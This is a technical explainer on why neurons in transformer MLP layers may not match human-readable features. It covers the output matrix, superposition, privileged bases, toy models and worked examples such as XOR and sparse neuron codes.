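# Why neurons in transformer MLP layers need not match human-readable features: the output matrix, superposition and the methods for recovering features

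## MLP layers, neurons and features

A transformer is the type of neural network behind current language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, or long list of numbers, for each token position. Two kinds of layer alternate in updating these vectors. Attention layers move information between positions, while MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers process each position separately. An MLP layer contains a few thousand hidden units, or neurons, and each neuron produces one number per token.

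Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a trained network by working out what its parts compute. Neurons seem like natural parts to study, because if each one stood for a single concept, researchers could start by labelling each neuron. In language models, most neurons proved hard to label. Researchers disagree about why and, more recently, about whether the neurons were as hard to interpret as they seemed.

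### One token through one layer

The vector at a token position goes by the name of the residual stream, a notion that comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. It is a running sum. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write it as

r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i)

where r(i) is the stream after the i-th block of the network, a(i) is the output of that block's attention layer and m(i) the output of its MLP layer. The stream starts out as a learned vector for the token, and at the end of the network a last matrix turns it into a score for every possible next token. Layers only ever add to the stream. To remove something, a layer has to add its negative.

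In GPT-2 small, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, the stream has 768 dimensions and each of the 12 MLP layers has 3,072 neurons. The layer computes

MLP(x) = W2 σ(W1 x + b1) + b2

Here x is the residual stream after a rescaling step, W1 and W2 are learned weight matrices, b1 and b2 are learned offsets (biases), and σ is a nonlinear function.

W1 has 3,072 rows of 768 numbers, one row per neuron. For each neuron, the layer multiplies the row and x entry by entry, sums the products and adds the neuron's bias. The result is large when x points in roughly the same direction as the row, so the row determines what the neuron detects. σ converts each of the 3,072 results into an activation. W2 maps the activations back to 768 dimensions, and each of its columns is one neuron's write vector. The layer multiplies each write vector by its neuron's activation, sums the results, adds b2, and adds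 the total to the residual stream.

For example, suppose a two-dimensional stream holds x = (2, −1) and the layer has three neurons with rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), ignoring biases and rescaling. The three readings are 2, −1 and 1. If σ sets negative numbers to zero, the activations are 2, 0 and 1. With write vectors (0, 1), (5, 5) and (3, 0), the layer's output is 2·(0, 1) + 0·(5, 5) + 1·(3, 0) = (3, 2), and the stream becomes (5, 1). Later layers receive only that sum, with no record of what each neuron contributed, so the design doesn't require any single neuron to represent a concept by itself.

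The function in the example is ReLU, the rectified linear unit: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Its graph is flat at zero for negative inputs and a straight line with slope one for positive inputs. GPT-2 uses a smoother relative, GELU, which Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel defined in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (2016) as

GELU(z) = z·Φ(z)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from the standard normal distribution falls below z. They reached it by imagining a unit that multiplies its input at random by zero or one, with one more likely the larger the input; GELU is the average result. For inputs far from zero it is nearly the same as ReLU: GELU(3) is about 2.996 and GELU(−3) about −0.004. In between it bends gently and dips slightly below zero, to about −0.17 near z = −0.75.

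Without σ, the two matrices would collapse into a single matrix, W2 W1, and the individual hidden units would have no significance of their own. They have some because σ acts on each neuron's number separately. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call coordinates singled out by the architecture in this way a privileged basis. A privileged basis makes a network's concepts more likely to line up with its neurons but doesn't guarantee that they will.

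### Gated neurons

Most current models have a more complicated hidden unit. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, replaced the single reading of x with the product of two. In the variant called SwiGLU, a neuron's activation is

a = Swish(g) · u, where g = w_gate · x and u = w_up · x

Swish(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)) is a smooth curve much like GELU. The neuron now has two reading vectors, w_gate and w_up, and one write vector, so the layer needs a third matrix. To keep the number of weights per layer the same, Shazeer cut the hidden units from 3,072 to 2,048 in a test model with a 768-dimensional stream. After 524,288 training steps, the SwiGLU version had a log-perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 1.636 on held-out text, against 1.677 for ReLU. Shazeer offered no explanation and credited "divine benevolence". *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama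 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models that use the design.

The main consequence for labeling neurons is that a gated neuron can fire strongly with either sign. A ReLU neuron's activation is zero or positive, so it can add its write vector to the residual stream but never subtract it. In a SwiGLU neuron, the gate g mostly determines whether the neuron fires, and u determines the sign when it does. With g = 4, the activation is about 11.8 if u = 3 and about −11.8 if u = −3. With g = −4 and u = 3, it is about −0.2.

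Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, illustrate this with an idealized neuron whose gate detects that a verb should come next, while its other reading vector, w_up, and its write vector both point along the direction for the word "review". When a verb is due, the neuron pushes the stream further towards "review" if it already leans that way, and further away if it leans away. They also note that flipping the signs of w_up and the write vector together leaves the layer's output unchanged, so which side of a neuron counts as positive is arbitrary.

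The two signs can therefore have different meanings. A strongly positive activation requires both the gate and u to be high, so w_gate + w_up is a fair approximation of what the neuron detects when its activation is positive. A strongly negative activation requires a high gate and a very negative u, so the corresponding approximation is w_gate − w_up. For this reason, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) treats every gated neuron as two features, one per sign. If a researcher pools positive and negative activations, the neuron may seem hard to interpret even when each sign has a clear meaning.

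### Features and superposition

The word "feature" has no settled definition. In most of this literature it means a property of the input that the network represents or computes with, such as "this text is in French". Elhage and colleagues considered three working definitions and leaned towards defining a feature as a property that a sufficiently large network would represent with a dedicated neuron, though they said they were not attached to this definition. They also suppose that networks represent features as directions in the space of activations, so that a feature's strength is how far the activation vector extends along its direction. The standard example comes from word vectors, where subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector near "queen". A single neuron firing alone also corresponds to a direction, and researchers dispute whether features lie along these neuron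 directions.

A neuron is monosemantic if it responds to one concept. Some neurons in image models, for example, respond to dog heads at any angle and apparently to little else. A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several concepts that seem unrelated. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes one in a small language model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Both labels depend on what an observer counts as one concept. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026) notes that responses that look unrelated may turn out to share a regularity once someone understands the computation they serve.

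Superposition is the leading explanation of polysemantic neurons. A network in superposition represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Elhage and colleagues deliberately produced superposition in a tiny network that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. It began to store extra features at overlapping angles when each was only rarely active. The overlap causes interference, an error in reading one feature that comes from other active features. Rarity limits this interference because the features are seldom active at the same time.

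Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, however. If one feature raises two gated neurons and another raises the first but lowers the second, both neurons respond to both features. Yet the two feature directions, (1, 1) and (1, −1), are at right angles, so they do not interfere. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), therefore defines superposition by the overlap between feature directions and whether the features can be read back, not by how individual neurons respond.

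### How neurons came to look unreadable

Early work on vision models found that some neurons do match human-readable features. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) reported on thousands of hours spent studying individual neurons, mostly in the image classifier InceptionV1. In one of its early layers, the researchers found neurons that respond to curved edges with a radius of about 60 pixels, each tuned to its own orientation. When they generated images to excite one of these neurons, the images showed curves. When they rotated a picture, one neuron gradually stopped firing and the neuron for the next orientation started. They also set the weights of a curve detector by hand, based on their understanding of how it worked, and the result behaved much like the original.

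The same essay contains the best-known counterexample, a neuron in a late layer of InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Images generated to excite the neuron showed whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts separately, so Olah and colleagues ruled out a subtle quality common to cats and cars. Such neurons made it much harder to trace how one layer builds on another. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five, the single weight between them represents 25 possible connections.

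Olah and colleagues also described a circuit (a small set of units and the weights joining them) in which a neuron that detected only cars, by responding to windows above wheels, passed its signal to several neurons in the next layer that mainly detected dogs. They thought the network was saving space by storing "car" across the dog neurons, and named the phenomenon superposition. In an October 2026 essay, Nick Cammarata, who found the circuit with Chris Olah, rejected this interpretation of both the circuit and the cat and car neuron.

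Language models looked worse. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues wrote that neurons matching clean features seemed to be rare in large ones. The following year, OpenAI used GPT-4 to write short explanations for about 307,000 neurons in a version of GPT-2. Only 5,203 of the explanations, about 1.7%, accounted for more than half of the variation in their neuron's activity. That figure depends on the explainer as well as the neurons, since a poor explainer will fail on a clean neuron too. But human raters fared no better on the one-layer, 512-neuron model that Bricken and colleagues studied, where the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 on their rubric. Cammarata explains in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that a score of 0 meant the rater could not form any hypothesis about the neuron.

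*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes two further observations that counted against using neurons as the unit of analysis. Representations appeared to change from layer to layer, and recalling a single fact appeared to involve many neurons at once. By the mid-2020s, most tools for looking inside language models used units other than neurons.

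Researchers hold four views of what the units of analysis should be. Elhage, Bricken and their colleagues hold that networks represent more features than they have neurons, so researchers must train a second network to learn a dictionary of those features. A second group notes that training rewards good predictions but not interpretable neurons, and proposes changing the layer or its training so that neurons match features. Supporters of parameter decomposition look for the units in the weights, and split those into simple components instead of splitting the activations. Cammarata, Tigges and colleagues argue that the neurons of current models are already readable, and that earlier researchers drew the wrong conclusion because they had weak tools and the models they studied had flaws.

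## What the output matrix does to neurons

### A sum of write vectors

Researchers who disagree about neurons agree on the algebra of the MLP layer. Let h_j be the activation of neuron j and w_j its write vector. For a layer with n neurons,

MLP(x) = h_1 w_1 + h_2 w_2 + … + h_n w_n + b2

Training fixes the write vectors, so the input determines only how much of each one the layer adds. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron as a steering vector that the context switches on. A steering vector is a vector that researchers add to the residual stream to change a model's behavior.

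A neuron in a later layer receives only this sum. If its reading row is r, neuron j contributes h_j (r · w_j) to its reading, ignoring the rescaling step and any layers in between. The number r · w_j therefore acts as the connection weight between the two neurons. The later neuron cannot read h_j alone if other write vectors also overlap with r.

In GPT-2 small, some write vectors must overlap, because each layer has 3,072 of them in 768 dimensions and at most 768 can be at right angles to one another. The overlap between a typical pair can be small, though. The Welch bound implies that the squared cosines between a write vector and all the others in its layer add up to at least 3 on average. If that minimum were spread evenly over the 3,071 other neurons, each cosine would be about 0.03, which is an angle of about 88 degrees.

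W2 also discards information. It turns 3,072 numbers into 768, so at least 3,072 − 768 = 2,304 dimensions of possible change in the activations have no effect on the output. These dimensions make up the null space of W2. The three-neuron layer from the previous section, with write vectors (0, 1), (5, 5) and (3, 0), has a null space of one dimension. Two very different sets of activations can therefore produce the same output:

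17·(0, 1) + 0·(5, 5) + 6·(3, 0) = (18, 17)

2·(0, 1) + 3·(5, 5) + 1·(3, 0) = (18, 17)

The second neuron is inactive in the first case and supplies most of the output in the second, but later layers receive the same output in both.

Changing one neuron's activation always changes the layer's output, unless the neuron's write vector is zero, but a random change to many neurons at once is mostly lost because the output matrix maps much of it to zero. In GPT-2 small, on average at least three quarters of such a change's squared length lies in the matrix's null space and has no effect on the output. A classifier trained on the activations may therefore detect a property that never reaches the rest of the network.

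However, the network can't produce every pattern of activations. The input x has only 768 numbers, so the activations it can cause lie on a bent surface of at most 768 dimensions within the 3,072-dimensional activation space. How much of the difference between two real inputs' activations falls in the null space depends on the trained weights, not just on the number of dimensions.

### AND, OR and XOR from two neurons

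A layer can compute a property exactly without having a neuron for it. Take two inputs, a and b, each 0 or 1, and two neurons:

h1 = ReLU(a + b)

h2 = ReLU(a + b − 1)

The first neuron counts how many inputs are on. The second fires only if both are on, so it computes AND. W2 can then produce three outputs:

AND = h2

OR = h1 − h2

XOR = h1 − 2·h2

XOR, or "exclusive or", is 1 if exactly one input is on. The formulas give the right answer for all four inputs:

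| a | b | h1 | h2 | AND | OR | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If the output lists AND, OR and XOR in that order, the first neuron's write vector is (0, 1, 1) and the second's is (1, −1, −2). The first neuron adds 1 to both OR and XOR for each input that is on. When both inputs are on, the second neuron adds 1 to AND, subtracts 1 from OR and subtracts 2 from XOR, so AND and OR equal 1 and XOR equals 0.

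Both neurons in this layer are easy to interpret, but a researcher who correctly labeled them "count" and "AND" would find no neuron for OR or XOR. The AND neuron is still necessary for XOR, since ablating it (setting it to zero) would change the XOR output for (1, 1) from 0 to 2.

The three outputs in the example fit into two neurons without interference because XOR always equals OR minus AND, so only two of them are linearly independent. A layer can therefore spread a property over several neurons even when it has enough neurons to represent every property without interference.

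These two neurons are also not the only pair that computes XOR. Another solution is

XOR = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a)

where one neuron detects "a without b" and the other "b without a". In the first network, the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) produce identical activations. In the second, different neurons fire for them, so the two activation vectors are at right angles. The networks agree on the four inputs that define XOR but differ in between: at a = b = 0.5 the first outputs 1 and the second 0.

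In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) trained two-neuron ReLU networks on XOR from random starting weights. They found six distinct solutions, which fell into two families. For each solution, they measured how similar the network's activations were for every pair of inputs. These similarities were almost uncorrelated between the two families.

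They also showed that the lists can be almost uncorrelated for networks that compute the same function. They added a neuron with a write vector of zero, then duplicated it and rescaled the copies, which changed the activations but not the output. Under certain conditions, choosing the version of the network with the smallest norm removes this ambiguity, because that version scales each hidden feature by its contribution to the function. The construction proves that a network's function doesn't determine its activations, but it doesn't estimate how much activations vary in this way in trained language models.

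### Permuting, rescaling and rotating the neurons

The activation function σ determines whether the neurons could be completely scrambled without changing what the layer computes. If they could, researchers would have no reason to expect individual neurons to be meaningful.

Reordering a layer's neurons doesn't change its output. If you swap two rows of W1, along with the matching biases and write vectors, the layer adds the same terms in a different order. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) notes that this works for any activation function that acts on each coordinate separately. A neuron's number is therefore arbitrary, but reordering doesn't change what each neuron computes.

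A ReLU neuron can also be rescaled without changing the layer's output, because ReLU(αz) = α·ReLU(z) for any positive α. Doubling a neuron's reading row and bias doubles its activation, and halving its write vector cancels the doubling. An activation of 10 in one ReLU neuron is therefore not necessarily stronger than an activation of 1 in another. A fairer comparison multiplies each activation by the length of its neuron's write vector.

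With GELU, no change to the write vector can make up for doubling the reading at every input, since GELU(2) is about 1.95 while 2·GELU(1) is about 1.68. The same is true of Swish, also known as SiLU. A gated neuron has some freedom to rescale because its activation is Swish(g)·u, which is linear in u. Multiplying w_up by any nonzero number and dividing the write vector by the same number leaves the neuron's output unchanged. Using −1 gives the sign flip that Gerstner and Schütze describe.

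Rotation would be a much more thorough scrambling, since it replaces every neuron with a blend of many. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out when a network can compensate for such a change. They looked for invertible matrices A that have a partner B such that

σ(Az) = B σ(z) for every z

If a matrix B satisfies σ(Az) = Bσ(z) for every z, the layer can apply A before the nonlinearity σ and cancel it afterwards by multiplying W2 by the inverse of B. Every invertible A has such a B when there is no nonlinearity, but with ReLU, A can only reorder the coordinates and rescale them by positive factors. *Relative Representations* (2024) reports that with GELU, A can also only reorder and rescale coordinates. GELU allows no rescaling, so only reorderings remain.

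A layer with two ReLU neurons shows why changing W2 cannot always compensate for a rotation applied before the ReLU. Suppose the neurons' readings are (−1, 1) for one input and (−1, −1) for another. The activations are (0, 1) and (0, 0), so the layer distinguishes the inputs. If we first rotate the readings by 45 degrees counterclockwise, they become about (−1.41, 0) and (0, −1.41), and ReLU turns both into (0, 0). W2 then receives the same activations for both inputs, so no choice of W2 can distinguish them.

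Godfrey and colleagues tested this prediction on a small image classifier with about 87% accuracy. They transformed one layer, froze the network up to that layer and trained the later layers for another 50 epochs (passes through the training data). The network lost much less accuracy after a random reordering and rescaling than after a random rotation.

Neurons form a privileged basis in the sense that σ acts nonlinearly along the neuron axes and no others. Particular weights can be exceptions. Since ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, two neurons with opposite input weights and opposite output weights can together pass z through the layer linearly. A layer with several such pairs could carry the same linear signal in rotated coordinates, so its function wouldn't favor one choice of neurons over another.

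A privileged basis seems to have some effect on what networks learn, at least in image models. Godfrey and colleagues rotated the activations of several models and counted how many of the resulting units matched human concepts. In a standard ResNet-50, an image classifier that applies ReLU to the layer outputs they examined, single neurons matched concepts more often than rotated blends of neurons did. This advantage disappeared in two models that had no activation function at that point.

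But the effect has limits. The same researchers also joined the early layers of one trained network to the late layers of another, using a connecting step that could only reorder and rescale neurons. The joined networks lost less than about 10 percentage points of accuracy at most layers. A connecting step that could mix neurons freely did significantly better, so two networks trained from different random starts don't simply learn the same neurons in a different order.

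### The axes of the residual stream

The argument about σ does not apply to the residual stream, where W2 writes its output. Every layer reads the stream through one matrix and writes to it through another. If the stream were rotated and the opposite rotation were put into every matrix that reads from it, the model would behave almost exactly as before.

*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) illustrates such changes of coordinates with a system that stores "noun" as (1, 0, 0), "singular" as (0, 1, 0) and "animal" as (0, 0, 1). In new coordinates, the same concepts could be (0.5, −3, 2), (1.5, 7, 4) and (6, −2.5, 1). Without nonlinearities, the system would behave identically. This example stretches the space as well as rotating it. In a transformer, the rescaling step depends on the vector's length, so only rotations come close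 to leaving the model unchanged.

By this argument, a single coordinate of the stream, such as number 412 of 768, should have no particular meaning. The activations before W2 do have privileged coordinates. Arora and colleagues suggest that this is why they found much smaller circuits among those activations than among the coordinates of the layer's output.

Real models depart from the theory, however. Tim Dettmers, a machine learning researcher, found that a few coordinates of the residual stream in large transformers reach values up to 20 times larger than any other. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) looked for the cause in a model with 200 million parameters and a stream of 1,280 dimensions. In a typical layer, between 20 and 60 coordinates produced extreme values somewhere in the test text.

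Their main measure was kurtosis, which is 3 for a normal distribution and higher if extreme values are common. If features point in random directions, the coordinates of the residual stream at one token should look like draws from a normal distribution. They measured a kurtosis far above 3. In randomly rotated coordinates, the same activations had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3, so the extreme values depended on the original axes.

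They then tested possible causes. LayerNorm, the usual rescaling step, treats the original axes slightly differently from others, but replacing it with a version that has no preferred axes didn't remove the extreme values. Rounding errors in computer arithmetic didn't seem to be responsible either, since rotating a trained model barely changed its prediction error. Finally, they trained a model with a different fixed rotation at every point where a layer reads from or writes to the stream. It performed as well as the original and had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3 in the stream, so transformers evidently don't need special axes there to work.

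The remaining possible cause was Adam, a training algorithm that adjusts the step size separately for every weight. Its updates therefore depend on the coordinates in which the model stores its weights, even if the model's function doesn't. The three researchers suspected Adam but said they had not proved that it was the cause.

In *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, Diego Caples and Rob Neuhaus trained the same 12-million-parameter model on children's stories twice, once with Adam and once with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which has no preferred coordinates. The excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near zero with SGD, though SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same prediction error.

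This is strong evidence that Adam causes the effect, at least in a small model. The training algorithm can therefore favor some axes even where the architecture doesn't. But high kurtosis shows only that some coordinates take extreme values, and those coordinates need not represent concepts.

### What "arbitrary mixing" means

Because W2 can contain any numbers, it can deliver any weighted sum of the activations, and later layers receive the same vector whether one neuron supplied it or fifty did. So nothing on the output side of the layer penalizes spreading a feature over many neurons, though this does not show that W2 scrambles the neurons.

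Weight decay, a common training penalty on the sum of the squared weights, need not discourage duplicate neurons. Suppose we replace one ReLU neuron with two copies and divide each copy's reading row, bias and write vector by √2. Each copy supplies half of the original output, so the layer's function is unchanged, and the sum of the squared weights also stays the same.

W2 doesn't force a network to spread concepts across neurons either. A network could give each concept its own neuron and write vector, and W2 would transmit those just as well. Whether networks do this depends on other factors, such as the nonlinearity, the training algorithm and a possible shortage of neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al.) treats a privileged basis as only a minimal condition for asking whether a neuron is interpretable.

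A trained W2 is not a random matrix, because training shapes each write vector according to when its neuron fires. In plain gradient descent, the update to w_j is proportional to

− Σ h_j(t) g(t)

where the sum runs over tokens t, h_j(t) is the neuron's activation at a token, and g(t) is the gradient of the prediction error with respect to the layer's output. The vector −g(t) is the direction in which changing the output would reduce the error fastest. The write vector therefore builds up directions that would have helped on the tokens where the neuron fired, in proportion to how strongly it fired. Tokens on which the neuron was silent contribute nothing.

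A neuron's write vector can become quite specific if the neuron fires in contexts that call for the same addition to the stream, but it becomes a compromise if those contexts call for different additions. Shone and Dunlap found that in the language models they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of cases. Such a low rate would be surprising if training had left the columns of W2 as arbitrary mixtures of concepts.

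### Reading and writing

A neuron's row in W1 determines which inputs make it fire, and its column in the output matrix, W2, determines what it then adds to the residual stream. What the neuron "represents" can mean either of these, and the architecture does not require them to be related.

Training connects a neuron's reading row to its write vector, w_j. In an ordinary ReLU layer, gradient descent changes the row only on tokens where the neuron fires. It pushes the row towards an input if adding more of w_j would have reduced the error there, and away from the input if it would have increased the error. The row therefore comes to select contexts where the write vector is useful, though these contexts can be very different from one another.

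Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that fires both when the model has to name the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it has to name John as the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron makes the model more likely to output the token "John". An automated description of when the neuron fires didn't mention John.

This is a gated neuron whose gate opens only when the neuron's activation is negative, so it adds the reverse of its write vector. A researcher who looked only at the write vector could easily miss this.

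This neuron looks polysemantic because the inputs that activate it concern both password tools and scripture, but its output has one role. Whether that role amounts to one concept is debatable, since the two Johns share only a name, although the name is what matters for predicting the next word.

The AND neuron from the earlier example, by contrast, fires under exactly one condition but raises one output and lowers two others. A complete and correct description of its inputs would leave out two of these three effects.

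Tigges and colleagues study a neuron from both sides, tracing which earlier neurons drive it and how later neurons use its output. Even when a neuron's write vector is clear, we can't tell from it how much difference the neuron makes, because the layer adds all the write vectors together. The catalog by Theiss and colleagues includes groups of neurons whose contributions cancel exactly. Each neuron in such a group may fire strongly and have a meaningful write vector, yet ablating the whole group would leave the layer's output unchanged.

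## The view that networks pack more features than neurons

According to the superposition hypothesis, training spreads features over several neurons because a network has more features worth representing than it has neurons.

A very large number of properties help to predict text, and most of them are rare. Elhage and colleagues point out that language models contain information about people with only a modest public presence, including several of the researchers themselves. They guess that these names make up far fewer than one in a million tokens. A neuron reserved for one of them would be inactive almost all the time.

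A layer can store more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction nearly at right angles to the others, because the number of such directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. If most features are zero at any moment, their values can often be recovered from a much shorter list of numbers, as in compressed sensing. Elhage and colleagues therefore suggest that a trained network is a noisy simulation of a much larger one in which every feature has its own neuron.

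### The toy model

To find out whether training produces such codes, Elhage and colleagues built a network small enough to inspect completely. Its input x is a list of n artificial features. Each one is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network has to compress x into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then rebuild it:

h = W x

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀ h + b)

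Column W_i of the matrix W is the direction that stores feature i, and the transpose Wᵀ reads each feature back along its own direction. Training minimizes the average of

Σ I_i (x_i − x′_i)²

where the importance I_i sets the cost of an error on feature i. In a language model, an important feature would be one that improves many predictions.

The ReLU at the output turns out to be essential. Without it, the loss behaves like

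Σ I_i (1 − |W_i|²)² + Σ I_j (W_j · W_i)²

where the second sum runs over all pairs of different features. The first sum shrinks as the network represents more features, because |W_i|² is 1 for a fully represented feature and 0 for a dropped one. The second sum is interference. In this linear version, the interference from an extra feature always costs at least as much as the feature gains, so the best network keeps the m most important features and drops the others, however sparse they are.

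The ReLU removes some of the interference. If only feature i is active and W_j points partly away from W_i, the reading for feature j is negative, and the ReLU sets it to zero, which is the correct value. A negative bias can let the ReLU remove small positive errors too, though it also shrinks the readings of active features. Most of the remaining errors occur when several features are active together.

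Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, in which two features share a single number. Each feature is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and the shared number h is the first feature minus the second. The decoder reads the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h). It fails only when both features are on, because h is then 0 and the decoder reads both as off. The expected squared error is 2p². A network that stores only the first feature and always reports 0 for the second has an expected squared error of p. Sharing gives a lower error when p is below one half, and at p = 0.01 the error is 50 times smaller.

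This threshold also depends on the second feature's importance. Suppose errors on the second feature have I times the weight of errors on the first, with I at most 1. Sharing then gives an expected loss of (1 + I)p², and dropping the second feature gives Ip, so sharing is better when p is below I/(1 + I). If the second feature is a tenth as important as the first, p must be below about 0.09, because sharing risks errors on the more important feature.

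The trained networks changed in the same way. In the example with five features and two dimensions, when features were zero 80% of the time, the network stored the four most important ones in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions, and dropped the fifth. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. As the researchers varied sparsity or importance, the best arrangement changed abruptly from one configuration to another.

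The arrangement also depended on correlations between features. Features that tended to occur together were usually at right angles, while features that never occurred together pointed in opposite directions, where sharing a dimension causes the least interference. Elhage and colleagues cautioned that the neat shapes may be partly specific to their model.

### Adding real neurons

The hidden numbers in that model are not neurons in the usual sense. Nothing nonlinear happens to them, so they have no privileged basis. Elhage and colleagues therefore added a ReLU to the hidden layer:

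h = ReLU(W x)

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀ h + b)

They trained this version with ten features of decreasing importance and five neurons. When features were active at least half the time, every neuron was monosemantic. When they were active between about 20% and 50% of the time, the three most important features kept their own neurons and the other two neurons jointly encoded three more. When they were active 4% of the time or less, each feature corresponded to a different one of the ten possible pairs of neurons.

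Here, a privileged basis made features line up with small sets of neurons instead of arbitrary directions, but it produced one neuron per feature only when features were common.

The model doesn't need the hidden ReLU to copy its input, a weakness its designers acknowledged. When they gave the hidden layer a bias, training pushed the neurons into the range where ReLU has no effect. They also reported the best of 1,000 training runs at each setting, because such small networks are hard to train well.

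### Six features in four neurons

A smaller code of the same kind is simple enough to check by hand. Four neurons form six pairs, so six features can each switch on a different pair. A neuron outputs 1 if any of its features is on and 0 otherwise. A feature counts as on if the average of its two neurons is above one half.

| Feature | Its neurons | Reading if only A is on | Reading if A and B are on | Reading if A and F are on |
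|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1, 3 | ½ | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1, 4 | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| D | 2, 3 | ½ | 1 | 1 |
| E | 2, 4 | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| F | 3, 4 | 0 | ½ | 1 |

If only one feature is on, the code across the whole layer identifies it without error. But each neuron is polysemantic, responding to three features, so a researcher who looked only at neuron 1 would see it respond to A, B and C and might find nothing they have in common.

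The code fails when two features are on at once. If A and B are on, D also reads as on. If A and F are on, all four neurons fire and all six features read as on. A better decoder wouldn't help in the second case, since B and E together, or C and D together, produce the same activations.

How much this matters depends on sparsity. If each feature is on independently 1% of the time, two or more are on in about 0.15% of inputs, which is one in 40 of the inputs where any feature is on. If each is on 20% of the time, two or more are on in about 34% of inputs, and the code is nearly useless.

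Larger layers can tolerate several active features at once. For example, 3,070 neurons, roughly the number in a GPT-2 small MLP layer, can be divided into ten groups numbered 0 to 9, each with 307 neurons numbered 0 to 306. Each feature is labelled by two whole numbers, a and b, from 0 to 306, and activates neuron a·x + b (modulo 307) in each group x. Because 307 is prime, any two features share at most one of their ten neurons.

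If five features are on, they can switch on at most five of the ten neurons belonging to any other feature, so the average of those ten is at most one half. The same threshold as before therefore reads every feature correctly. This code has 307 × 307 = 94,249 features, about 31 per neuron, and each neuron responds to 307 of them.

This example shows the strongest form of superposition. A layer can store far more features than it has neurons and recover them exactly, provided that few are on together. Almost no neuron in such a layer would have a sensible label. However, the example shows only that such codes exist, and its features are either on or off.

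### From storing to computing

An MLP layer has to compute new features as well as store existing ones, and copying an input doesn't test computation. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained a network to output the absolute value of each input, which now ranged from −1 to 1. They used 100 features and 40 neurons. If features didn't share neurons, each would need two ReLU neurons, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and the network could compute only 20 of them.

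When features were active 30% of the time or more, every neuron represented one feature. At 10%, a few neurons also represented other features, and at 0.1% all of them were highly polysemantic. At intermediate levels, many neurons responded strongly to one feature and weakly to several others. The researchers noted that neurons in language models often look similar, with strong activations that suggest a clear meaning and weaker ones that don't fit it.

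The network also learned a way to control interference. Consider an idealized neuron that reads two inputs, a and b, as

h = ReLU(2a − b/2)

and adds h/2 to the output for |a| and 2h to the output for |b|. If b = −1 and a = 0, then h = ½. The output for |b| is correctly 1, and the output for |a| is wrong by only ¼. If a = 1 and b = 0, then h = 2. The output for |a| is correctly 1, but the output for |b| is wrong by 4. A second neuron fires when a is positive and pushes the |b| output below zero, where the final ReLU removes the error. The pair works as long as a and b are rarely active together.

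In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) asked how far this sharing can go. Their task was to compute the AND of every pair of m inputs, each 0 or 1. The obvious solution uses one neuron for each AND, or m(m − 1)/2 neurons in total.

Their construction connects each neuron to a random subset of the inputs with weight 1 and gives it a bias of −1, so it fires if at least two of its inputs are on. A neuron connected to inputs 3, 8 and 20 fires for any two of them, so its output alone doesn't identify the pair. The output matrix computes "3 AND 8" by averaging all the neurons connected to both 3 and 8. If only those two inputs are on, each of these neurons outputs 1, so the average is 1. If only inputs 3 and 20 are on, the neuron connected to 3, 8 and 20 gives a false signal, but most of the neurons in the average aren't connected to 20 and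 output 0.

Hänni and colleagues proved that the number of neurons needed grows only as a power of the logarithm of m, for any fixed accuracy and any fixed limit on how many inputs are on. If the inputs arrive in superposition, √m neurons suffice, up to logarithmic factors. They also describe layers that correct small errors between steps, so that a deep network can chain such computations.

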